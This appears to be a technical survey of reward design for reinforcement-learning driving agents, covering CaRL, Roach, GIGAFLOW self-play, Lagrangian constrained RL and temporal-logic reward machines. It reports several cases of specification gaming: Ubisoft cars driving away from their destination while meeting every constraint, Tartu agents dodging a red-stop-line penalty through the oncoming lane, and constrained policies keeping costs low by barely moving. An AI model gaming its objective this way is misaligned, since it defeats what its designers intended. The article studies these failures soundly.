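In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All could see the returns for 15 pairs of recorded landings and knew which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. With such small groups, the size of the benefit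 is very uncertain.

Tuning was still laborious even with the score, so the researchers also had a program fit a reward directly to people's preferences. In Gran Turismo, rewards fitted with their method captured particular driving styles more clearly than those fitted with the usual method.

Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to decide which generated rewards to train agents on, but later found that it reliably predicted the better agent only with about 100 comparisons. Their searches collected ten per round, so filtering rewards this way probably helped little. Muslimani and colleagues, who introduced the coefficient, warn that it can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what people believe.

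The choice of drives matters as much as their number, because a reward can overfit to these test cases too. Suppose the engineer ranks following the road above cutting across the grass, but only for the horseshoe. A reward with a road penalty of 5 matches that ranking and scores 1. If the engineer adds the same comparison for the hairpin, the reward ranks one pair correctly and the other incorrectly, and its score falls to 0.

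## Do rewards with fewer terms train better drivers?

A reward with fewer weights gives a designer less to tune. To test whether it also trains better drivers, Jaeger and colleagues compared Roach's reward, a sum of five terms, with a reward built around route progress alone, which they used to train a planner called CaRL. CaRL's reward performed better, but the two rewards differ in more than the number of terms, and some of the strongest driving policies were trained with rewards that are long weighted sums.

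### Roach's five terms

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained Roach with PPO in CARLA at ten steps per second. The reward at each step adds up:

- **Speed:** $1 - |s - s_{\text{desired}}|/6$, where $s$ is the car's speed in metres per second and 6 is the highest desired speed.
- **Position:** −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its planned route.
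- **Heading:** −1 for each radian between the car's direction and the route's.
- **Steering:** −0.1 if the steering command has changed by more than 0.01 since the last step.
- **Ending:** $-1 - s$ for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign, and −1 for straying more than 3.5 metres from the route or standing still for 90 seconds. All of these end the episode.

The desired speed is 6 metres per second on a clear road and falls to zero as the car nears an obstacle. A hand-written hazard detector determines what counts as an obstacle, and its mistakes in training carried over into Roach's driving. On motorways Roach slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, because the detector had treated them as obstacles. It also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector's narrow field of about 40 degrees missed vehicles and pedestrians to the right. Zhang and colleagues say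 the speed term helped training substantially, but they recommend a better detector or a less artificial term.

The sum also discourages driving early in training. A car that drives perfectly earns 1 point per step, and a car stopped on its route on a clear road earns 0. A beginner driving at 3 metres per second, one metre off-centre, gains 0.5 for speed and loses 0.5 for position, so it also earns 0, or less if its heading is off.

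### Multiplying instead of adding

CaRL's reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed during the step, each $p_{i,t}$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a small penalty at the end of the episode. In CARLA there are five factors:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
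| Distance from the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| A collision forecast within one second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable driving | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car breaks more of six comfort limits |

Major infractions end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for 90 seconds. $T$ is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise.

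On a one-kilometre route, every 10 metres are worth 1 point. A car that covers 10 metres at 4 km/h above the limit (a factor of 0.5) and a quarter of the way from the lane centre to the marking (a factor of 0.75) earns 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 points, and it can't go back to earn the rest. Every factor multiplies progress, so a parked car earns nothing for being centred and comfortable. But a penalty factor also has no effect on a step in which the car doesn't move, so the comfort and collision-forecast factors stay in force for 500 steps after a violation.

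Ending the episode also removes some of the trade-offs between reward terms that caused trouble on the invented route. A car that cuts across the grass loses all the reward it could still have earned, and it gets no direct reward for saving time. Designers don't have to retune a penalty for leaving the road when the next hairpin has a different shape.

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for designing the reward. The total reward must be finite, here 100 points for a route, so a car can't accumulate reward by waiting at green lights. The reward should specify what to achieve but not how, so it contains no rule-based planner. Finally, the drive that earns the most reward should also score best on the benchmark's metric. In CARLA that metric is the driving score, which multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

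CaRL's reward follows the second principle less strictly than the other two, because its lane-centre factor still specifies where the car should drive. Jaeger and colleagues included that factor because cars trained without it drove unnaturally and without regard to lanes. The third principle guarantees agreement between the reward and the metric only for a perfect drive. All drivers trained so far are imperfect, and the reward can rank two of them in the opposite order from the metric.

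The reward is "simple" in structure because it has one source of points, but an engineer still has to set five penalty factors, six ending conditions and several thresholds.

### What happened with larger mini-batches

PPO estimates how to change the policy by averaging over a mini-batch, a group of recorded simulator steps. Larger mini-batches make the estimate less noisy and let many simulators collect data in parallel, which makes long training runs practical.

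Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with two mini-batch sizes and tested them on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes. Each route is one to two kilometres long and has between 5 and 21 dangerous situations. The table gives the average driving score out of 100 over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
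|---|---:|---:|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the smaller mini-batch, Roach's reward trained better drivers than CaRL's, as earlier researchers would have expected. With the larger mini-batch, the score for Roach's reward fell sharply and the score for CaRL's nearly doubled. When each reward is used with its better mini-batch size, CaRL's scores 38 and Roach's scores 34, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

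On many routes, the policies trained on Roach's reward with the larger mini-batch didn't drive. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to a local minimum, a mediocre behaviour that any small change makes worse, even though a very different behaviour would be much better. Standing still fits this description because a policy that starts moving early in training loses points for position and heading before it can steer well enough to gain from speed. Noisy updates might push a policy out of a local minimum, and a larger mini-batch reduces that noise by averaging over more steps.

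CaRL offers this as a hypothesis, and the experiment allows other explanations. The mini-batch was enlarged by collecting four times as many steps before each round of updates, so the policy received a quarter as many updates for the same amount of driving. By the end of training, the policy with Roach's reward had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer, so it may have been improving slowly rather than permanently stuck. Training with CaRL's reward worked despite the reduced number of updates, so having fewer updates isn't harmful in itself, but the policy with Roach's reward may have needed longer training or a different learning rate.

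They also found that Roach is sensitive to such settings. When they raised the learning rate to PPO's usual value for Atari games and kept the reward, mini-batch size and other settings the same, Roach's driving score fell from 22 to 2.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the number of terms. CaRL's reward has no hazard detector, multiplies penalties instead of adding them, and lets the car stray 30 metres from its route instead of 3.5. Any of these differences could affect the results more than the number of terms does.

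### From 10 million samples to 300 million

The larger mini-batches allowed Jaeger and colleagues to train CaRL on 300 million simulator steps, about 30 times as many as earlier work, in a week on one eight-GPU machine. They compared it with planners of other kinds on the same routes:

| Planner | How it works | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
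| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitates PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |

The benchmark gives PDM-Lite the type and settings of each dangerous situation, an advantage no real car would have, and PDM-Lite applies rules written for that type. CaRL drove 31 per cent faster than PDM-Lite on average but collided with other vehicles at twice the rate. Its most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit by cars that ran red lights.

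The 42-point lead over Roach overstates the effect of the reward. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and better settings raised that to 34 with the same reward. CaRL also had a much wider view of the road. At 10 million steps, this view lowered its score from 41 to 31, but Jaeger and colleagues found it important for passing 50. Scaling up then raised the score from 31 to 64. They report no run of Roach's reward at 300 million steps, so the argument that the simpler reward made this gain possible depends on the mini-batch experiment.

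### The survival bonus in nuPlan

The same design needed a change for nuPlan, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route. After finishing, the car had no more points to earn and nothing to lose by crashing, and the trained planners drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues added a constant bonus for each step the car survives:

$$r_t^* = 0.4\,r_t + \frac{60}{150}$$

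There are 150 steps in a simulation, so survival is worth up to 60 points and the route up to 40.

They also trained a version that abandons multiplication for the soft penalties. It adds progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, copied from nuPlan's own score. These are the results on 1,118 scenes, first with traffic that replays recordings and then with traffic that reacts to the car:

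| Planner | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL, multiplied penalties | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, added terms | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The weighted sum scored highest, but it was trained for 1 billion steps instead of 500 million. Jaeger and colleagues generally advise against weighted sums because a similar reward did worse in their preliminary CARLA experiments, where policies could end up not driving. In nuPlan, the car starts at the recorded driver's speed, so it can't begin at a standstill, and recorded traffic may hit it if it stops. This supports their explanation of the CARLA failure and suggests that starting conditions can determine whether a weighted sum works.

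### Should a training reward rank parking above a crash?

In CARLA, CaRL's reward fails the crash-versus-idle test because crashing earns 49 points and idling earns 0. With the survival bonus, it passes. A car that crashes halfway along its route and halfway through the simulation earns 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6 points, only slightly less than the 60 points for standing still throughout. Finishing earns 100, so driving has the higher expected return unless the car crashes on more than about 79 per cent of its trips.

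The CARLA failure follows partly from the third principle. A parked car gets a driving score of 0, while a car that drives half the route, collides and goes no further scores above 0, at about 32 if the infraction multiplies the score by 0.65. Any reward that ranked these two cars as the metric does would fail the test.

There is a practical argument for not requiring a halfway crash to rank below parking. That ranking would need $T$ to exceed 50, so a beginner that crashes after a tenth of the route would score below −40 and would do better not to move.

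That argument applies only to cars that are just starting to learn. It could be addressed by raising $T$ as the car improves, as Knox and colleagues suggest for collision penalties, but Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ fixed. Their reward is a reasonable way to teach driving, but a higher return under it is poor evidence that a car is safe enough to drive.

### Adding terms in a fixed setting

A more controlled comparison comes from Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, who kept the simulator, network and learning algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. The algorithm was soft actor-critic, an alternative to PPO, and the scenes were nine-second recordings of real traffic. Their three rewards build on one another:

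- The safety reward subtracts 1 for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light.
- The navigation reward also adds 0.2 for each step with progress and subtracts 0.6 for each step off the route.
- The behaviour reward also adds 0.5 for each comfortable step and up to 0.3 for speed, and subtracts 0.6 for exceeding the limit. (The printed formula takes a maximum in the speed term where a minimum seems intended.)

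| Reward | Episodes without failure | Collisions | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 96.7% | 2.2% | 79% | 57% |
| Navigation | 97.3% | 1.8% | 165% | 50% |
| Behaviour | 96.2% | 2.5% | 200% | 35% |

Progress is measured relative to the recorded driver, so a value above 100 per cent means that the car went further than the recorded driver did. The navigation reward also had the best overall score, 0.86, compared with 0.83 for behaviour and 0.67 for safety. The safety reward produced drivers that were slow but did not stop altogether, probably because recorded traffic would run into a stopped car.

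The behaviour reward made the cars less comfortable even though it rewarded comfort. Charraut and colleagues suspect that comfort is hard to learn and that the incentive for speed overshadowed it. The weights alone don't explain this, because the reward for a comfortable step is larger than the most the speed term can give. Even a term with a large weight can therefore fail to produce the behaviour it measures. The differences in safety are small and each reward had only three training runs, so the experiment mainly shows that a progress term helped and the further terms brought no overall gain.

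### Goal, collision and road edge

Self-play can work with even fewer terms. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the learning vehicles in a scene, so the traffic improves along with the learner. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used three terms: +1 for reaching a goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. They trained with PPO for a day on one GPU, using scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic.

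In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.8 per cent of agents reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. These figures slightly overstate how well the policy drives, because some vehicles start right beside their goals. At least one agent failed in about 9 per cent of scenes, and Cornelisse and colleagues estimate roughly one crash per 30 minutes of driving.

Such a sparse reward works here partly because the task is short. Every goal lies within nine seconds of the start, so even a poor policy sometimes reaches one. There are no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the reward has no term for comfort.

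This reward can also favor a collision over waiting. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a car that hits another vehicle once and still arrives scores 0.25, while one that waits safely until time runs out scores 0. Cornelisse and colleagues found more collisions and road departures in scenes with distant goals, where agents tried to squeeze past others before the deadline. They don't attribute this to the weights, but it is consistent with them.

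### Long sums that worked

GT Sophy shows that a reward with many terms can train a good driver, at least in a racing game. Its reward combined progress and overtaking with penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and several kinds of collision. Wurman and colleagues reported in 2022 that it beat champion human players of Gran Turismo. Jaeger and colleagues themselves cite that work among the studies that found simple rewards insufficient once other cars were present.

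GIGAFLOW, a self-play simulator from Apple, is closer to ordinary driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) rewarded agents for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, and staying centred and aligned with the lane. They also penalised running red lights and stop signs and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. This reward has most of the terms of a conventional driving reward, though they call it minimalistic.

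As in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, each agent draws its own reward weights at random and receives them as input to the shared policy. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No agent can see another's weights, so each has to cope with unpredictable neighbours. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting these inputs, without retraining the policy for every change of weight.

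After 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, a single GIGAFLOW policy beat the best earlier specialists on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic, against 93.1 for the best version of CaRL. In GIGAFLOW's simulator, with every agent set to prioritise safety, it averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. All the agents were copies of the same policy, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would drive among people.

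These results also show that large mini-batches don't make every weighted sum fail. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained with PPO on batches of 256,000 steps, 250 times the size at which Roach's reward failed, and their weighted sum still worked. Random weights may be part of the reason, since agents with small penalties have less to lose by moving, but the benchmark results don't test this.

Jaeger and colleagues object that learning a whole family of policies is wasteful and that someone must still tune the weights afterwards. GIGAFLOW used over a trillion samples, about a thousand times as many as CaRL's 1 billion, to reach a similar nuPlan score. But GIGAFLOW's total includes a sample for every vehicle in a scene, and its simulator runs much faster, so Jaeger and colleagues estimate that both used a similar amount of computation overall.

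The approach has caught on: *Pictura* (2026), a newer self-play simulator, also gives each agent its own weights for a sum of many terms.

### A partial reproduction in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach to train two policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies scored 29 and 30 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW's scored 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size, they had far less training, and they weren't trained on CARLA's towns, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

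Some of the failures did come from the reward. It penalised crossing a red stop line, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from their simulator. Sisask and colleagues propose closing the loophole with another reward term, which would penalise driving through a junction on red.

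The exact weights sometimes mattered little. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale up to 1, made no visible difference. Collisions depended more on the vehicle with the lowest collision weight. In 49 per cent of them, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1.

The policy also failed to learn priority rules that the reward left out. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a stop line, there were no crashes, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. Avoiding collisions without learning who should go first works among copies of one policy, but could be dangerous among people who expect others to follow the rules.

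Sisask and colleagues would like to reward correct yielding but haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent. Using 10,000 maps and no human data cut it to 3.2 per cent, so more varied roads helped more than human examples, at least for avoiding crashes.

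## Can required limits replace hand-set weights?

Engineers usually set a penalty weight as a substitute for a requirement they could have stated directly. On the invented route, the engineer wanted the car to stay on the road and guessed that a penalty of 5 points per second would keep it there. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states the requirement as a limit, such as being off the road at most 1 per cent of the time, and the training program finds the penalty.

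### A penalty that adjusts itself

The designer chooses one reward to maximise, a cost for each unwanted event and a limit on each cost:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is its expected cost of kind $k$, and $d_k$ is the limit. Most methods turn this back into a weighted sum, the Lagrangian:

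$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

Each $\lambda_k$, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a penalty weight that changes during training. The policy learns to increase $\mathcal{L}$ with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. At intervals, the program also updates each multiplier, using a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$$

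Suppose a car is off its path 30 per cent of the time and the limit is 10 per cent. With a multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the new multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.1. The car now loses 1.1 points instead of 1 for each time step it spends off the path. The multiplier keeps rising until the car is off the path no more than 10 per cent of the time. If that share drops to 5 per cent, the next update lowers the multiplier by 0.025.

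Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training with the right fixed multiplier would in theory solve the same problem, but finding that multiplier can be as hard as learning the task. So the main benefit of a limit is that it automates the search for a weight. An engineer can also keep the same limit on a new track. The multiplier could rise above 2 for the horseshoe bend and above 8 for the hairpin without anyone choosing either value.

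However, the limit has to apply to the right quantity. Cutting the hairpin takes half a second, about 1 per cent of a 50-second drive, so a 2 per cent limit on time off the road would let the car cut it on every drive. Limiting the share of drives with any shortcut would be closer to what the engineer wants.

### Limits on yes-or-no events

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, made limits easier to choose by allowing only yes-or-no costs. The cost is 1 at every step where the event happens and 0 otherwise, so a limit on its average is a limit on the share of time the event occupies. With costs on arbitrary scales, researchers sometimes had to train an unconstrained agent first to find sensible limits. A designer can also require the opposite behaviour by swapping the 1s and 0s, whereas changing a penalty into a bonus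 could give the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

Researchers at La Forge, a research group of the games company Ubisoft, trained game characters to walk to a goal. To show how hard it is to set weights by hand, they first tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the only requirement was to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, all seven runs met it and many also did the task well. When they added a second requirement, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time, only 2 of 49 runs produced good policies. With a third, keeping enough energy 99 per cent of the time, none of 343 runs succeeded. A finer search might have found a suitable combination, but it would have needed even more training runs.

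Their own method had to cope with multipliers that grow without bound. To test this, the team gave an agent the impossible requirement of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's learning had collapsed by then. Roy and colleagues prevented this by making all the weights, including the main reward's, add up to 1:

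$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The program adjusts the numbers $z_k$ in place of the multipliers, and $a_0$ sets the share left for the main reward.

When several limits are unmet, their multipliers can take nearly all the weight. If five multipliers are at 0.18 each, the main reward gets only 0.10. When the researchers imposed five limits together, the agent met them but failed completely at reaching the goal, although it had managed the task under each limit separately. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a limit.

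They solved this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes. The multiplier for this requirement replaced the main reward's own weight whenever the multiplier was larger. Since the main reward included points for getting closer to the goal, the agent had useful feedback even while it was breaking other limits. It learned to meet all five limits and reach the goal within 10 million training steps. The method also worked with four limits on a much larger map, where training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80 per cent.

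### Ubisoft's cars

A later intern project, described in Brodeur's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, applied the method to vehicles. The cars start at arbitrary places on a varied map, each with a randomly generated path and target speed, and have to reach the end of the path at the right speed. Game designers could use such cars to check that routes are drivable.

Brodeur had seen a reward function of almost 400 lines of code elsewhere in the company. For this project, he instead used three yes-or-no constraints and a sparse reward, and the program set their weights. The constraints covered leaving the path, driving above the target speed, and driving below it.

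Speed needed two constraints because no car can hold a target speed exactly. If a single constraint limited how often the car was "not at the target speed", that event would occur at every step, and its weight would grow until training stalled on an impossible task. Instead, one constraint limits the share of time spent above the target, and the other limits the share spent below it. The car is always either above or below, so the two shares add up to 100 per cent, and the two limits must add up to at least that. Limits of 55 per cent each would be feasible and leave some room, while limits of 40 per cent each could not both be met.

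These limits restrict how often the car misses its target speed, but not by how much. With a target of 20 metres per second, a car that spends half its time at 10 and half at 30 meets both limits. Brodeur considered a single constraint on leaving a range around the target, but rejected it because the width of the range and the limit both set how strict the constraint is, which makes the limit hard to interpret. That is inconvenient, but a range would rule out this kind of driving.

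A few hours into training, the cars turned round and drove away from their destination at the target speed until the episode ended, while meeting every constraint. The path constraint measured only a car's sideways distance from the path, so a car could satisfy it while driving in the wrong direction. Only the sparse reward could have encouraged the cars to reach the destination, but cars that always drove away never received it.

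Brodeur added a fourth constraint, which required the car to progress along its path. After about 20 hours of training, the cars followed their paths, and those that started facing the wrong way had learned to turn round, though no rule required it. He shows the result in videos but gives no success rates or comparison with a weighted reward.

### Hyper-local tuning or a missing requirement?

Brodeur found the missing constraint by trial and error, but progress along the path is part of the task on every path and map, and in every training run. Someone who had never seen the cars turn round could have listed this constraint from the start. Adding it is therefore better described as correcting an incomplete specification, which Knox and colleagues accept as a reason to change a reward.

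The limit attached to the constraint is more open to overfitting. A car may make steady progress on flat ground but need to back up and try again on a steep hill, so a progress limit adjusted until the cars looked right on one map could be too strict on another. An engineer can tune limits by trial and error just as easily as weights. A test on a map kept out of training would help settle the question, but Brodeur doesn't report one.

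### Limits against weighted sums on recorded roads

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared limits with hand-set weights on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded scenes. They started with a vision-language model that had learned by imitation to plan four seconds of driving, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Most versions used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several plans for the same scene and compares each with the group's average.

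The constrained versions maximised a mixture of progress, comfort and similar measures. They allowed at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction in at most 1 per cent of scenes each. These are results on the difficult recorded scenes, with the benchmark's overall score running from 0 to 1:

| Training | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
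|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, informed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GRPO, limits | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PPO, limits | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The informed weights were based on the starting model's faults, with 0.8 of the total on staying in the drivable area. Both hand-weighted versions still scored lower than the model did before reinforcement learning, because they became less safe as they gained progress. With the limits, the model drove more safely but made less progress. The study tested only two sets of weights, so it can't rule out that other fixed weights would do as well as the limits, but it shows that a reasonable guess can do much worse.

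Neither constrained version met all its limits in testing. The GRPO version left the drivable area in 7.2 per cent of scenes, about seven times the limit.

The algorithm's details also affect whether a multiplier works as intended. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if the program adds up the weighted terms first, changing one multiplier alters the influence of all the others. When the terms were added first, the drivable-area limit received nearly all the weight and the car still missed its target. For the results above, Girgis and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each term separately before adding them.

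Limits are a natural choice where physics determines the threshold. For example, *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses adaptive multipliers to restrict how fast a racing car rotates and how far it slides sideways, with boundaries based on tyre grip.

### Multipliers that overshoot

A multiplier accumulates past violations, so it responds late. Suppose a multiplier of 3 would keep a car on its path, but the policy takes many updates to adapt. In the meantime, the multiplier climbs well past 3, and the car becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls until the car starts leaving the path again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings by also basing the multiplier on the size of the current violation and how quickly the cost is changing.

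In later tests, this helped only sometimes. Spoor and colleagues compared the two kinds of update on eight simulated robot tasks, and neither was consistently better. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the simple update averaged a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6. Stooke's method had a return of 22.3, but its average cost was 27.5. On a task with a simulated car, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates of 90 per cent for the simple update, 85 per cent for Stooke's and 50 per cent for a newer method.

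Very large multipliers can also disrupt learning. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a vehicle-control study, fast-growing multipliers led to huge policy updates with both PPO and another algorithm, though the researchers trained each only once.

Some hand tuning remains. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the research toolkit OmniSafe, results are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. If these are too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limits. Roy and colleagues used a step size of 0.03 on their small map and 0.00005 on the large one, where they updated the multipliers far more often.

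### On average or on every drive

The usual limit applies to the average over many drives. If the average cost may be at most 25, a car can meet the limit with three drives that have zero cost and a fourth that has a cost of 100. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, warn that a car that stays in its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe. Their method shows the agent how much of its cost allowance is left during the drive and replaces the normal reward with a large penalty once the allowance runs out. The agent can become more careful as the allowance shrinks.

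Another approach is to learn a separate multiplier for each state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning for cars, also uses these multipliers to detect states from which the car cannot keep the constraint. An infinite multiplier is a sign of such a state, and the program treats any multiplier above a set threshold as infinite.

In practice, policies may not meet even a limit on average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained ten policies with PPO and Lagrange multipliers on a hard MetaDrive setting, with a cost limit of 25 per drive. In 500 test drives, 39.2 per cent exceeded the limit and 31.6 per cent exceeded four times the limit, or 100, so the average cost was above 31.

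A policy can also keep its costs down by hardly driving. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives its costs from rules about the order of events, reports that PPO with Lagrange multipliers had a route score of only 0.077 and a collision rate of 0.233 in CARLA. On a simulated racing track, Tetteh and Fleming found that none of their policies completed even the first of seven stages in 1,000 test drives. Average cost rose almost in proportion to distance travelled, so a low cost mostly meant the car had barely moved.

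*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), an earlier paper on the same racing task, reported a return of 31.8 with costs within the limit for one of these policies, which made it look successful. That return included a shaping bonus from a model that compared camera images with descriptions of good driving. When Tetteh and Fleming later measured the task reward alone, it was 0.06.

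## How is a rule written in logic turned into a reward?

A limit on how often something happens can't express a rule about the order of events, such as the rule that a driver at a stop sign must stop at the line and then go when the junction is clear. Suppose two cars cross the line at 2 metres per second with the junction clear. One stopped first, and the other slowed down without stopping. Their positions, speeds and surroundings are the same, so any reward computed from the present state and action alone is the same for both, although only the first car followed the rule.

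Researchers call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the current step. A reward for one-time checkpoints depends on more than that, because the program has to record which checkpoints the car has passed. A designer could handle the stop sign the same way, by adding a hand-written "has stopped" flag to the state. With temporal logic, the designer can work out systematically which flags a rule needs.

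### From a formula to a machine

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It starts from propositions, which are true or false at each time step, and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and operators such as "until", "eventually" and "always". The stop-line rule needs three propositions: the car is standing just before the line (*stopped*), the car is crossing the line (*crossing*), and the junction is free (*clear*). With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and $\mathcal{U}$ for "until", the rule is

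$$\neg\text{crossing}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\big(\text{stopped} \wedge (\neg\text{crossing}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;(\text{crossing} \wedge \text{clear}))\big)$$

In words, the car doesn't cross until it has stopped, and then doesn't cross until it can do so with the junction clear. "Until" also requires the event that follows it to happen eventually, so a car that waits at the line forever breaks the rule.

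Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual route from such a formula to a trained policy:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them, which accepts exactly the sequences of events that satisfy the formula.
2. The program adds the automaton's current state to the agent's own state.
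3. The designer attaches rewards to the arrows, so that a high return corresponds, at least roughly, to satisfying the formula.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy.

An automaton with rewards on its arrows is a reward machine. Designers can also draw one directly, without writing a formula. The machine for the stop line has four states:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{approaching} \xrightarrow{\ \text{stops at the line}\ } \text{stopped} \xrightarrow{\ \text{crosses, junction clear: } +1\ } \text{done}\\[4pt]
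&\text{approaching} \xrightarrow{\ \text{crosses the line}\ } \text{violation} \xleftarrow{\ \text{crosses, junction not clear}\ } \text{stopped}
\end{aligned}
$$

The machine starts in "approaching" and stays where it is when no arrow applies. Only the arrow into "done" carries a reward.

The agent's new state is a pair $(s, u)$, where $s$ describes the car and its surroundings and $u$ is the machine's state. Of the two cars at the line, the first has $u$ = "stopped" and earns 1 point for crossing, while the second has $u$ = "approaching" and earns nothing. The reward is Markovian again when computed from the pair, so PPO can train on it without changes. The state space grows at most fourfold.

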